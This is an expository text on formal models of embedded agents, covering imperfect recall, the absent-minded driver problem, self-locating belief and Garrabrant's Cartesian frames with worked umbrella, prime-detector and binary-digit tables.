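# Formal Models of Embedded Agents with Fallible Memory

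## What standard models of an agent take for granted

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will bring about. Its standard models separate the agent from the world. The agent takes in information and picks an act, the world responds, and the theorist asks which way of picking does best. This is close to the truth for a player at a chessboard, but it fits an *embedded agent* much less well. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on and reasons about, as every person, animal and machine is. In the 1950s, game theorists began to classify players who forget. Philosophers have asked what it is to be ignorant of one's own place in the world, and artificial intelligence researchers have more recently tried to describe an agent without first separating it from its surroundings. The resulting formal models give up different parts of the standard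 picture, so this section first describes that picture as a whole.

Standard models usually describe an agent and its environment interacting in a loop. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and, in many versions, a reward. Each action is a function of the whole history of their interaction so far, and each observation is a function of that history plus the latest action. AIXI, an idealised learner that weighs every computable environment, works this way.

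The loop rests on four assumptions. First, a *fixed boundary*, set at the start, separates the agent from its environment. Second, the *inputs and outputs are given*, so the agent has a list of possible acts and the environment is a function from acts to observations. Third, the agent has *perfect recall*, since its act may depend on the entire record. Fourth, the agent has a *known position*, since it can count the entries in the record to find which step it is at, and the loop has only one place for an agent to occupy. A model is *dualistic* if it sets the agent outside its environment and joins the two only by fixed inputs and outputs.

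### An agent outside its world and an agent inside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows what these assumptions make possible by comparing two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not part of the game. Emmy acts in the real world. She has no function to give inputs to, only an environment that contains her, and the action she takes is a fact about that environment. She is also smaller than the environment, so she cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about it. *Embedded World-Models*, a companion text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the modeller,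 which would be as big as the modeller itself.

Demski and Garrabrant list four ways Emmy's situation differs from Alexei's. She lacks well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. These differences give reasons for each of the loop's four assumptions to fail, though they do not match the assumptions one to one and do not include forgetting.

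Standard models assume a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. But if Emmy consists of ordinary parts, other parts of the world can damage or replace them, and she can rebuild herself. A large enough world may also contain copies of her. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, should one of them reason as though its decision controls both? According to Demski and Garrabrant, that depends on where one draws the line around "yourself", which physics doesn't determine.

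A simple choice shows the trouble with taking inputs and outputs as given. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it knows itself well enough to know that it will take the $10, then the probability that it takes the $5 is zero, and computing the expected utility of taking the $5 by conditioning on that act involves a division by zero. Proof search can also fail. Suppose the agent searches for proofs about what each act leads to, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this is the better act, and otherwise takes the $10. Let *P* be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0". If *P* has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of *P* is then true, and so is the second, because a conditional whose "if" clause is false counts as true. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true, and the agent can prove this.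 By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P*" can also prove *P*. *P* therefore has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5.

Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally at random gives it real data about both bills. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this is enough in general. In their example, a woman applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. If she stole during a rare random trial, she might go unpunished, while a settled habit of stealing would lose her the job, so she would learn the wrong lesson about the habit from the trial. They also point out that the $10 looks obvious to us only because we are outside the problem. Anyone who writes down a decision problem has already divided the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole in it, which in their view is most of the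 work.

Perfect recall fails because a full record of acts and observations grows at every step, while a physical store has a finite size. The store is also part of the world, so other things in the world can overwrite it. An agent that loses its memory may also lose track of its position, since it can no longer count its steps. Even with its memory intact, an agent that knows it has a copy with the same experiences may know everything about the world except which of the two it is.

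### Policies, information sets and recall

Game theory has a format that can express forgetting exactly. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes it for a single decision maker. A decision problem is a tree. A history is a sequence of moves, some by the agent and some by chance, and each complete history *z* has a utility *u*(*z*). The agent's decision points are grouped into *information sets*, each containing points that the agent cannot tell apart when it acts. The same acts must be available at every point in a set.

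A *policy* is a rule that gives an act, or a probability for each act, for every information state the agent can be in. (Game theorists say "strategy".) It cannot prescribe one thing at one point of an information set and something else at another, because the agent would have no way to follow it. Where a policy prescribes probabilities and the agent comes to the same information set twice, Piccione and Rubinstein have the agent roll the dice afresh each time. Write *p*(*z* | *b*) for the probability that policy *b* leads to the complete history *z*. The *ex ante optimal policy* is the policy with the highest expected utility as judged before the problem begins, that is, the *b* that maximises

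$$\sum_z p(z \mid b)\,u(z).$$

An ex ante optimal policy is chosen before the problem begins, and this timing matters even for an agent that forgets nothing. In a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance and may show it to Bob, who then states how likely he thinks it is that the card is high. She loses nothing if he is certain it is low, 25 cents if he is at one half, and a dollar if he is certain it is high. Alice seems to do best by showing a low card when she draws one. But Bob is good at working out how Alice thinks, so if her policy is to show only low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is high, and her expected loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, she loses 25 cents every time. The ex ante optimal policy is therefore never to show the card, even when it is low and showing it would cost her nothing.

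An agent has *perfect recall* if it never forgets what it knew or what it did. Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, and game theorists mostly neglected imperfect recall afterwards. To define perfect recall, Piccione and Rubinstein assign each decision point an *experience*, which is the sequence of information sets the agent has been in and acts it has taken, ending with its current information set. A problem has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set have the same experience. An agent can violate this by forgetting what it once learned about a chance event or which act it took earlier. It can also violate it through *absentmindedness*, memory loss so complete that one course of events passes through the same information set more than once. Absentmindedness rules out perfect recall because the experience at the later point extends the experience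 at the earlier one, so the two differ.

An agent can meet the definition without having anything like amnesia. A driver who pictures every junction perfectly may still fail to work out that he has reached the seventeenth. The "agent" may also be an organisation whose members share the same interests but act at different times and cannot communicate, an interpretation that Piccione and Rubinstein take from a 1957 paper by Isbell.

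A policy covers the whole problem. Much of decision theory is about the single act instead, and there two schools disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the common starting point: to find the expected utility of an act *A*, go through the possible states *S* and add up

$$P(S \text{ if } A)\; u(A \,\&\, S).$$

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) and *causal decision theory* (CDT) disagree about what "if" means in "what will happen if the agent does this". EDT reads it as ordinary conditional probability, so it recommends the act with the highest expected utility when the act itself is treated as evidence. CDT recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, locates the same disagreement one step earlier, in whether the states in a decision table must be probabilistically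 independent of the acts (EDT) or causally independent of them (CDT).

CDT and EDT recommend the same action in most choices, but they disagree when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. Whatever the copy does, defecting gives the agent a slightly better outcome, and the agent has no causal influence on the copy, so CDT recommends defection. EDT recommends cooperation because cooperating is strong evidence that the copy cooperates too, and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. An absentminded agent may be in a similar position with respect to itself, since what it does at one visit to an information set is evidence about what it does at the other, whether or not one causes the other.

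### Not knowing where one is

Absentmindedness leaves an agent with a peculiar gap in its knowledge, and two philosophers gave the standard descriptions of such gaps in 1979. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe that *he* was making a mess. No substitute for "I" explains this change. Believing "John Perry is making a mess", for example, would explain it only if he also believed that he was John Perry. The same is true of beliefs about time. A professor who has believed all morning that the meeting starts at noon sits still at noon, then gets up because he has come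 to believe that it starts *now*.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every truth about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Since they have no facts about the world left to learn, they must lack something else, a *self-locating belief*, which is a belief about who, where or when one is, as distinct from what the world is like. The example answers a defender of the older view, on which every belief is a belief that the world is a certain way, who might say that Perry's shopper was merely missing some fact about the supermarket.

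Lewis's remedy is to define the objects of belief using *centred worlds*, an idea he takes from Quine, instead of possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) treats a centred world as a triple $\langle w, t, i\rangle$ of a world, a time and an individual, which is like a world with a "you are here" mark on it. An ordinary belief about the world rules out whole worlds, while a self-locating belief can keep a world and rule out some of the marked positions in it. Perry keeps the objects of belief the same and complicates the state of believing, so that two people in the same state can believe different things. The difference between the two approaches seems to matter little for decision theory, and Lewis's is easier to calculate with. He writes that once probabilities and utilities are put on centred worlds rather than worlds, "all else is just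 as before."

One of his examples shows why an agent might need to assign utilities to something more specific than a whole world. An amnesiac has worked out that he is one of two lost men, one in the Stanford library, where the way out is down, and the other in the Widener library at Harvard, where the way out is up. If both men go down, the man at Stanford gets out and the man in Widener does not. Both outcomes occur in the same world, so an agent that can assign utilities only to whole worlds cannot value one above the other.

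Lewis also considers an insomniac who knows he is awake all night but wonders, at 3:49 a.m., what time it is. Lewis attributes this ignorance to a "time-slice" of the man, the man as he is at that moment, rather than to the man as a whole, so he lets time-slices have their own beliefs. An agent that loses its memory in the middle of a problem is in the same position, except that the answer matters for solving the problem.

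### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein give the example that nearly everyone since has argued over. A man sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. To get home, he must take the second exit off the highway, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot recall whether he has already passed another. He knows all this while still in the bar, but he may not use notes or any other memory aid.

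Both exits are therefore in a single information set, which he reaches twice unless he leaves at the first exit. He gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he always continues. To get 4, he must continue at the first exit and leave at the second, but a policy that prescribes a definite act must prescribe the same one at both exits. He could also choose at random at each exit.

The absent-minded driver problem keeps the fixed boundary between agent and environment and the given set of actions, and drops only perfect recall and known position. Like Lewis's gods, the driver can know everything that happens in his world without knowing where he is in it. If he is certain that he will always continue, he knows the entire course of the night, down to the motel, but at an exit he still does not know which exit it is.

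Piccione and Rubinstein call the case a paradox because two reasonable principles seem to conflict in it. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not reconsider it unless his information or preferences change, and the driver knew from the start that he would come to an exit. The second is that at each decision point he should maximise his expected payoff, given his beliefs at the time about where he is. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Motty Perry reply that the driver faces different considerations in the bar and on the road, but that a careful analysis finds no inconsistency between them.

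## Cartesian frames: describing an agent by what it can bring about

The absent-minded driver problem still assumes a fixed boundary and a given list of acts. Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Demski, tried to relax those assumptions in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020). He objected that standard models take both as basic and also commit the theorist to one way of dividing the world into variables. He instead starts from a set of possible worlds and asks which differences between them are up to the agent. He then tries to derive inputs, outputs and time from the answer.

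Let *W* be a set of possible worlds, each of which may be a whole history. A *Cartesian frame* over *W* is a triple

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W,$$

where *A* is the set of the agent's options, *E* is the set of the environment's options, and the function · takes one option from each and returns the world $a \cdot e$ that results. When both sets are finite, the frame is a table with a row for each element of *A*, a column for each element of *E*, and a world in each cell. It looks like the payoff table of a two-player game, except that the cells hold worlds where a game has payoffs. Mathematicians already knew these objects as Chu spaces. Garrabrant gave them a new name because reading them as descriptions of agents raises new questions about them.

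Garrabrant describes the elements of *A* as possible ways the agent can choose to be, rather than as outputs. A theorist who uses the loop of acts and observations has to decide where the agent's boundary runs, and so whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she says. A frame doesn't require this decision, because all that matters about a row is which world it leads to in each column. A row may stand for one movement, for a policy that covers a year of movements, or for a way of thinking. The agent need not even be an object that persists through time.

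The list of worlds *W* is third-personal in the sense that an outsider could write it down without marking anyone in it as a chooser. The frame adds a first-person view by separating what depends on the agent's choice from what does not. The same list can have many frames. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a version of the theory for philosophers, gives the example of a corporation, its sales department and a personal assistant, each of which can have its own frame. Within any one frame, the line between agent and environment is as sharp as it is in the loop, but it now belongs to a way of looking at the worlds rather than to the worlds themselves. A frame contains only what the agent could bring about and, unlike Lewis's centred worlds, does not mark anyone's position.

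### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

In place of outputs, Garrabrant uses the facts that an agent can force to be true or false. A property of the world is a subset *S* of *W*, such as the set of worlds in which woolly mammoths exist. *S* is *ensurable* if some row lies entirely inside it, and *preventable* if some row lies entirely outside it:

$$\begin{aligned}
S \in \mathrm{Ensure}(C) &\iff \exists a \in A\;\, \forall e \in E:\; a \cdot e \in S,\\
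S \in \mathrm{Prevent}(C) &\iff \exists a \in A\;\, \forall e \in E:\; a \cdot e \notin S.
\end{aligned}$$

*S* is *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable. If an agent can ensure *S*, it has an option that brings about *S* whatever the environment does, so it needs no information about the environment to use that option.

Suppose an agent must decide whether to carry an umbrella (*u*) or not (*n*) without knowing whether it will rain (*r*) or be sunny (*s*). There are four possible worlds, including *ur*, in which the agent carries an umbrella and it rains.

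| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | *ur* | *us* |
| no umbrella | *nr* | *ns* |

The first row makes {*ur*, *us*} ensurable and the second makes {*nr*, *ns*} ensurable. Every larger set that contains one of these is also ensurable, which brings the total to seven. Only the original two are controllable, as the agent can guarantee either that it has an umbrella or that it has none. It can also ensure "umbrella or sun", the set {*ur*, *us*, *ns*}, by carrying the umbrella, but it cannot prevent this set because that would require a row containing only *nr*.

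An agent that can ensure a property can also ensure everything that follows logically from it, because a row whose outcomes all lie in a set also has all its outcomes in any set containing that set. The theory therefore does not distinguish an agent's immediate motor output from the consequences that the output guarantees.

### Observing as choosing conditionally

A frame has no sensory channel, so observation also has to come from the agent's options. Garrabrant's idea is that an agent observes whether *S* holds if it can make any of its choices depend on *S*. For two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, let $\mathrm{if}(S, a_0, a_1)$ be the set of options *a* such that, for every *e* in *E*,

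$$a \cdot e \in S \Rightarrow a \cdot e = a_0 \cdot e, \qquad a \cdot e \notin S \Rightarrow a \cdot e = a_1 \cdot e.$$

Each option in this set carries out the conditional policy "if *S*, do as $a_0$ does, and otherwise do as $a_1$ does". *S* is *observable* if the set contains at least one option for every pair $a_0$, $a_1$ in *A*.

The agent that chooses blind cannot observe rain, the set {*ur*, *nr*}. To carry an umbrella exactly when it rains, it would need a row that reads *ur*, *ns*, but its table has no such row. Its only observables are the trivial ones, the empty set and *W*.

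Now let the agent see the weather before it chooses.

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | *ur* | *us* |
| no umbrella | *nr* | *ns* |
| umbrella only if rain | *ur* | *ns* |
| umbrella only if sun | *nr* | *us* |

Seeing the weather gives the agent two more rows. Joining the rain cell of any row to the sun cell of any other always gives a row of the table, so the agent observes rain. Its observables are the empty set, {*ur*, *nr*}, {*us*, *ns*} and *W*. Besides having an umbrella and having none, it can now ensure or prevent that the umbrella matches the weather, {*ur*, *ns*}, and that it doesn't, {*nr*, *us*}.

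Garrabrant deliberately treats neither pair of rows as more basic. It seems natural to start with "umbrella" and "no umbrella" and build the two new rows from them as policies, but one could also start with the new rows. "Umbrella" is then the more complicated policy of doing what "umbrella only if rain" does if it rains and what "umbrella only if sun" does if it is sunny.

In his third case, a meteor may hit the earth before the agent is born. The new world *m* contains no agent and so no decision about umbrellas.

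| | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | *ur* | *us* | *m* |
| no umbrella | *nr* | *ns* | *m* |
| umbrella only if rain | *ur* | *ns* | *m* |
| umbrella only if sun | *nr* | *us* | *m* |

Every row now contains *m*, so an ensurable property must include *m* and a preventable property must exclude it. No property can be both, so the agent controls nothing. It can still ensure {*ur*, *us*, *m*}, which means carrying an umbrella unless the meteor strikes. Garrabrant mentions that one could avoid this result by counting ensurable properties as the agent's outputs, or by assuming that there is no meteor, which deletes the third column and restores all four controllables. He still emphasizes controllables because they have other convenient features. But control looks brittle in a theory without probabilities, since one column that the agent cannot affect removes all of it, however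 unlikely the meteor is.

The agent's observables are {*ur*, *nr*}, {*us*, *ns*}, {*m*} and every union of these, including the empty union. So the agent "observes" whether the meteor strikes, although it never exists in the world where that happens. It can follow the policy "if the meteor strikes, do as $a_0$ does, and otherwise do as $a_1$ does" by choosing $a_1$, because both options have the same result in the meteor column.

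### Why nothing is both observable and controllable

In all three tables, no property is both observable and controllable. Garrabrant proves that this holds for every frame in which *E* is nonempty.

The proof first shows that if *S* is observable, every column lies either entirely inside *S* or entirely outside it. Suppose some column *e* is mixed, so that $a_0 \cdot e$ is outside *S* and $a_1 \cdot e$ is inside. Because *S* is observable, there is an option *a* in $\mathrm{if}(S, a_0, a_1)$. By definition, if $a \cdot e$ is in *S*, then $a \cdot e = a_0 \cdot e$, which is outside *S*. If $a \cdot e$ is outside *S*, then $a \cdot e = a_1 \cdot e$, which is inside *S*. Both cases are contradictory, so no column is mixed.

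Now suppose that *S* is also controllable. Then some row lies entirely inside *S* and another lies entirely outside it. Since *E* is nonempty, there is at least one column. That column meets both rows, so it is mixed, which contradicts the first step.

The contradiction works like the liar paradox. If an agent could observe whether it was going to carry an umbrella, it could adopt the policy of carrying one exactly when it was not going to. The condition on *E* matters because in a table with rows but no columns, every row trivially lies both inside and outside every *S*. In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020), Garrabrant shows that such tables are the only exceptions.

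The first step of the proof shows that an agent can observe a property only if no column is mixed, but this condition is not sufficient. When the agent chooses without seeing the weather, it has no control over rain and both columns are unmixed, but it still cannot observe rain because it lacks the rows for conditional policies. The same step shows that an agent can both observe and ensure a property only if the property is inevitable. The row that ensures *S* puts a cell of *S* in every column, and since no column is mixed, the whole table must lie inside *S*. Garrabrant takes this separation of observables from controllables as a hint of temporal order, with what an agent observes coming "before" what it controls, and he later builds an account of time on it.

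Oddly, the definition implies that an agent with only one option observes every subset of *W*. Consider a bystander whose table has one row and four columns, with cells *ur*, *nr*, *us* and *ns*. A conditional policy asks the bystander to copy one option if *S* holds and another if it does not. Both must be the bystander's only option, so taking that option carries out every conditional policy. The bystander therefore observes all sixteen subsets of *W* and controls none of them. If the table instead has four rows and one column, with the same cells, the agent controls every subset except the empty set and *W*, and observes only those two.

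By this definition, the powerless agent observes everything and the all-powerful agent observes nothing, the opposite of what one would expect. Garrabrant replies that in a theory built only from choices, the nearest thing to an input is whatever an agent can condition its choices on. This is consistent, but far from the ordinary meaning of "observe". An agent that can only carry an umbrella observes the weather by this definition. It stops observing the weather if it gains the option of leaving the umbrella at home but can't make that choice depend on the weather. The definition requires that missing information not restrict the agent's choices, and an agent with one option meets that requirement without having any information.

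### When two frames describe the same situation

Two tables can be written differently and still offer an agent the same choices. Suppose one table lists "carry the black umbrella" and "carry the blue umbrella" as separate rows, but the worlds in *W* do not include the colour. Then the two rows contain the same world as each other in every column, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe them as the same act as far as the agent is concerned.

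To compare two frames, one therefore deletes duplicate rows and columns. Rows $a_0$ and $a_1$ are duplicates if $a_0 \cdot e = a_1 \cdot e$ for every *e*, and columns $e_0$ and $e_1$ are duplicates if $a \cdot e_0 = a \cdot e_1$ for every *a*. Keeping one copy of each row and column gives the frame's *biextensional collapse*, and *Biextensional Equivalence* notes that the result is the same whether one deletes duplicate rows or duplicate columns first. Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent* if their collapses match apart from the labels on the rows and columns. Garrabrant proves that equivalent frames have the same controllables and observables, so neither depends on how many copies of an option the theorist writes down.

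Working up to equivalence also gives a second definition of observation. If an agent can observe *S*, its frame is equivalent to a combination of two smaller frames. In the first, the agent knows that the world will be in *S* and chooses only what to do in that case. In the second, the agent does the same for worlds outside *S*. Garrabrant (2020), in slides also titled *Cartesian Frames*, rebuilds the second umbrella table this way. One agent picks *u* or *n* for rain, and the other picks *u* or *n* for sun. The pair *uu* is "umbrella", *nn* is "no umbrella", *un* is "umbrella only if rain" and *nu* is "umbrella only if sun". On this definition, an agent can observe the weather if it can choose separately what to do in each kind of weather.

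### How finely the world is described

Whether two rows are duplicates depends on which details the worlds in *W* include. If a function *p* maps *W* onto a set *V* of worlds, then *V* is a *coarse* version of *W*, since *p* may merge worlds that differ only in some detail. Replacing each cell $a \cdot e$ with $p(a \cdot e)$ turns a frame over *W* into a frame over *V*.

In *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020), Garrabrant uses an example to show what can happen to observation. An AI will receive a number and must say whether it is prime. It can compute the answer, which makes it hot, and report it correctly or incorrectly. It can also say "prime" or "not prime" without thinking, which keeps it cool unless it first wastes energy. Each world's label has three letters, which show whether the number is prime (P) or not (N), whether the answer is accurate (A) or inaccurate (I), and whether the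 machine is hot (H) or cool (C). The last two columns of the table leave out the third letter.

| Strategy | prime | not prime | prime, heat ignored | not prime, heat ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compute, answer correctly | PAH | NAH | PA | NA |
| compute, answer incorrectly | PIH | NIH | PI | NI |
| don't think, say "prime" | PAC | NIC | PA | NI |
| don't think, say "not prime" | PIC | NAC | PI | NA |
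| waste energy, say "prime" | PAH | NIH | PA | NI |
| waste energy, say "not prime" | PIH | NAH | PI | NA |

If heat is ignored, the last two strategies duplicate the two before them. The remaining four rows contain every combination of a cell from the prime column with a cell from the nonprime column, as in the second umbrella table, so the AI observes whether the number is prime. If heat is included, the AI does not observe this. The policy "if the number is prime, say 'prime' without thinking, and otherwise say 'not prime' without thinking" needs the row PAC, NAC, in which the AI is right both times and stays cool, but the AI has no strategy with that row.

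The AI and the number are the same under both descriptions, so what is observable depends on the level of description as well as on the observer and the thing observed. Garrabrant explains that an agent carrying out a conditional policy differs internally from one that would have done the same thing regardless, and that a property can be observable only at a level of description that omits this difference. If both descriptions can express a property, an agent that observes it in the finer one also observes it in the coarser one, but the reverse does not always hold. By contrast, the agent controls such a property in both descriptions or in neither.

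With heat included, the AI fails to observe primality because it has strategies that keep it cool. If it could only run hot, its four remaining rows would again contain every combination, and it would observe primality. Physical agents can usually act without looking, and looking usually leaves some trace in them. So in a description of the world down to its last particle, they would seem to observe very little in Garrabrant's sense. Observation on this account is relative to a coarse description, and anyone who wants to say what a physical system observes has to choose one first.

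### What the framework takes for granted

Garrabrant says his theory takes three things as basic: the agent's ability to "freely choose" between options, the ways those options can correspond to world histories, and a notion of when two histories count as the same in a coarse model. The first is a large assumption for a theory of embedded agents. If the laws of physics are deterministic, those laws and the initial state of the world yield only one history, and that history does not determine what the other rows of the table should contain.

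The $5 and $10 bills show how this assumption helps. The agent's frame has a row for each bill, with the right amount of money in each, and both rows stay in the table even if the agent is certain to take the $10. This avoids both the division by zero and the misleading proof. But whoever wrote the table already knew what would follow from each act, which is what the agent had to work out.

Frames also contain no probabilities or utilities. Garrabrant accepts this because the theory is about what an agent could do, and he leaves it to others to add what the agent does or should do. This is a serious gap for decision theory because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, without a probability measure over environments the framework cannot express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility. They list adding such a measure as future work and expect utilities to be easier to add.

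Cartesian frames also cannot show which parts of a physical system are agents. Any table of the right form counts as a frame, and swapping a frame's rows and columns always gives another frame, with the former environment in the agent's role. The mathematics does not determine which of the two is the real agent. Methods that try to locate agents start from physical or causal descriptions.

The last gap concerns *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Suppose the AI in the example knows that its number is 91. Since 91 is 7 times 13, there is no possible world in which it is prime, and the table has only a "not prime" column. Every cell is then a world where the number is not prime, so the AI observes this fact before it has done any arithmetic. One could add a column in which 91 is prime, but *W* would then have to contain impossible worlds,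 and the theory does not describe what happens in them. Garrabrant comes closest to the subject in a footnote, where he suggests, without developing the idea, that using several incompatible ways of dividing the worlds into variables might let one say that a rough description of a computation comes "earlier", in some logical time, than its exact details.

Garrabrant accepts so many limits because he thinks the dualistic picture is often useful, and he wants to keep what is useful in it while treating it as a high-level approximation with known limitations. If inputs, outputs and time are derived from a table, he expects them to depend less on exactly where one draws the boundary, and to have partial and approximate versions for odd cases. His model for this is Judea Pearl's work on causality, which derives a causal diagram from a joint probability distribution over many variables. This is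 a good defence of frames as a language for describing options, but a weaker one of frames as an account of agency in natural terms, because they still assume choice from the start. Garrabrant's next project was more ambitious in this respect. In the AXRP podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), he discusses a different structure intended to model how things depend on one another without taking belief or agency as primitive.

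Garrabrant and colleagues propose a use for frames in philosophy that builds on coarse worlds. The statistician Leonard Savage distinguished *small worlds*, decision problems whose states, acts and outcomes the agent knows, from the larger and more detailed problems behind them, which may be too large for the agent to think about. Savage could not say in general what guarantees that the best act in a small world is also the best in the larger one. Joyce later approached the problem by refining decision problems step by step. One can write both problems as frames and connect them by a function *p*.

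In their example, the larger world records whether someone gets an apple, an orange or chocolate as a snack, and the smaller one records only how much she enjoys it, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. She can ask for chocolate or not, and there are four possible environments: only oranges, only apples, oranges with chocolate, and apples with chocolate. Replacing the snacks in the cells with these values removes the distinction between apples and oranges, which did not matter to the decision. Columns that differed only in the kind of fruit become duplicates, so the four environments collapse into two, fruit alone and fruit with chocolate.

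This works because *p* merges only outcomes that she enjoys equally. The prime detector shows how merging outcomes can fail. If an AI that aims to be accurate ignores heat, its best option appears to be computing the answer and reporting it correctly. But if overheating does more harm than a right answer does good, the AI does better to guess and stay cool, and it can't discover this from the small world alone. So frames offer a clear way to state Savage's problem, but not the guarantee he was looking for. To know that a coarse description is safe, an agent must know that the merged outcomes are equally good, which requires evaluating the detailed world it was trying to avoid thinking about.

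## Time, forgetting and moving the boundary in Cartesian frames

Garrabrant relates separate frames, such as those of a corporation and its sales department, through *subagents*. One agent is a subagent of another if the larger agent's choice can be seen as the joint result of the subagent's choice and something outside the subagent. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this idea to a single agent at two different times as well as to members of a group, so subagents are the natural place to look for memory in the theory.

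### Giving up options and joining a team

An *additive subagent* faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options. Suppose a driver can take the seaside road, the highway or a country road, and the weather can be rainy, cloudy or sunny. Her Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each road and a column for each kind of weather. If she vows never to take the country road, the table loses a row but keeps all three columns, so the driver after the vow is an additive subagent of the driver before it.

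A *multiplicative subagent* is like a member of a team. The team's act combines the acts of its members, so from one member's point of view, whatever the others do is part of the environment. Formally, *C* is a multiplicative subagent of *D* if there are sets *X*, *Y* and *Z* and a function *f* from $X \times Y \times Z$ to *W* such that, up to equivalence,

$$C = (X,\; Y \times Z), \qquad D = (X \times Y,\; Z),$$

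and both frames send *x*, *y* and *z* to the world $f(x, y, z)$. The team *D* chooses *x* and *y* together, while *C* chooses only *x*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every case of subagency combines these two relations: the larger agent first gives up some options, and the subagent is then a team member within what remains.

Four operations change a frame. *Committing* deletes rows, as the driver's vow does. *Assuming* deletes columns, as ruling out the meteor does in the umbrella example. *Externalising* moves part of the agent's choice into the environment, leaving a smaller agent to make the rest. *Internalising* moves part of the environment's choice into the agent. For the agent that chooses its umbrella without seeing the weather, internalising the weather gives a table with four rows and one column, in which the agent picks both the weather and the umbrella.

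To externalise part of a choice, divide the agent's options into blocks, and let *B* be the set of blocks. The environment now picks a block *b* as well as its old option *e*. An option for the new agent is a function *q* that names one of the old options in each block, and the outcome is

$$q \star (b, e) = q(b) \cdot e.$$

The new agent has to choose an option in every block because the environment picks the block. One can also externalise a fact about the world by putting two options in the same block whenever they agree on that fact in every column.

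### How losing a choice can add options

Garrabrant uses externalising to describe an agent that acts more than once. His example, in *Category-theory-first approaches*, is a three-digit binary number that two players write together. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe picks the second, and Yosef picks the third. Zoe can pick 0, pick 1, copy Yosef's first digit or reverse it. Yosef has two choices of first digit and the same four ways of responding to Zoe's digit, so he has eight options.

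| Yosef's first digit, then his third | Zoe picks 0 | Zoe picks 1 | Zoe copies | Zoe reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy Zoe | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then reverse Zoe | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1, then copy Zoe | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
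| 1, then reverse Zoe | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Yosef sees Zoe's digit before he picks his last one, but he does not observe it in the sense of being able to make every choice depend on it. No row contains a policy such as "start with 0 if Zoe picks 0, and start with 1 if she picks 1". The column in which Zoe copies contains both 000 and 110, so her digit there depends on his first.

Externalising the first digit splits the rows into two blocks, the top four and the bottom four. The later Yosef chooses one row from each block, which gives him 4 × 4 = 16 options. The environment pairs one of the two blocks with one of Zoe's four options, which gives eight columns, but only four are distinct, one for each possible pair of opening digits. Each of the sixteen rows specifies which third digit Yosef would write after 00, 01, 10 and 11.

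Yosef loses a choice but ends up with twice as many options, because the later Yosef must say what he would do after either first digit. The earlier Yosef picked the first digit himself, so instructions for the other first digit made no difference to the outcome, and policies that differed only in those instructions were duplicates. The later Yosef observes both opening digits but no longer controls the first. He still controls the third digit, including whether it matches either of the others.

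This suggests a definition of partial observation. A property is observable *after time T* if the agent can observe it once *T* has been externalised. Yosef can observe Zoe's digit after the first digit, but not from the start.

### Time as a sequence of partitions

In that definition, *T* is a partition of *W*, that is, a division of the possible worlds into blocks that do not overlap. If each world is a complete history, any moment gives such a partition: two histories are in the same block if they agree up to that moment. A later moment never puts back together histories that an earlier one separated, so time becomes a sequence of nested partitions

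$$T_0, T_1, \dots, T_n,$$

which starts with all of *W* in one block and ends with every world in a block of its own. Externalising each partition in turn gives a sequence of frames. At $T_0$ nothing has happened, and the agent is the original one. At $T_n$ everything it does belongs to the environment, and it has one option left. For the agent that chooses its umbrella blind, this last frame is a single row with cells *ur*, *us*, *nr* and *ns*. That is the bystander who observed every property and controlled none, and who looks less odd as an agent whose choices are all in the past.

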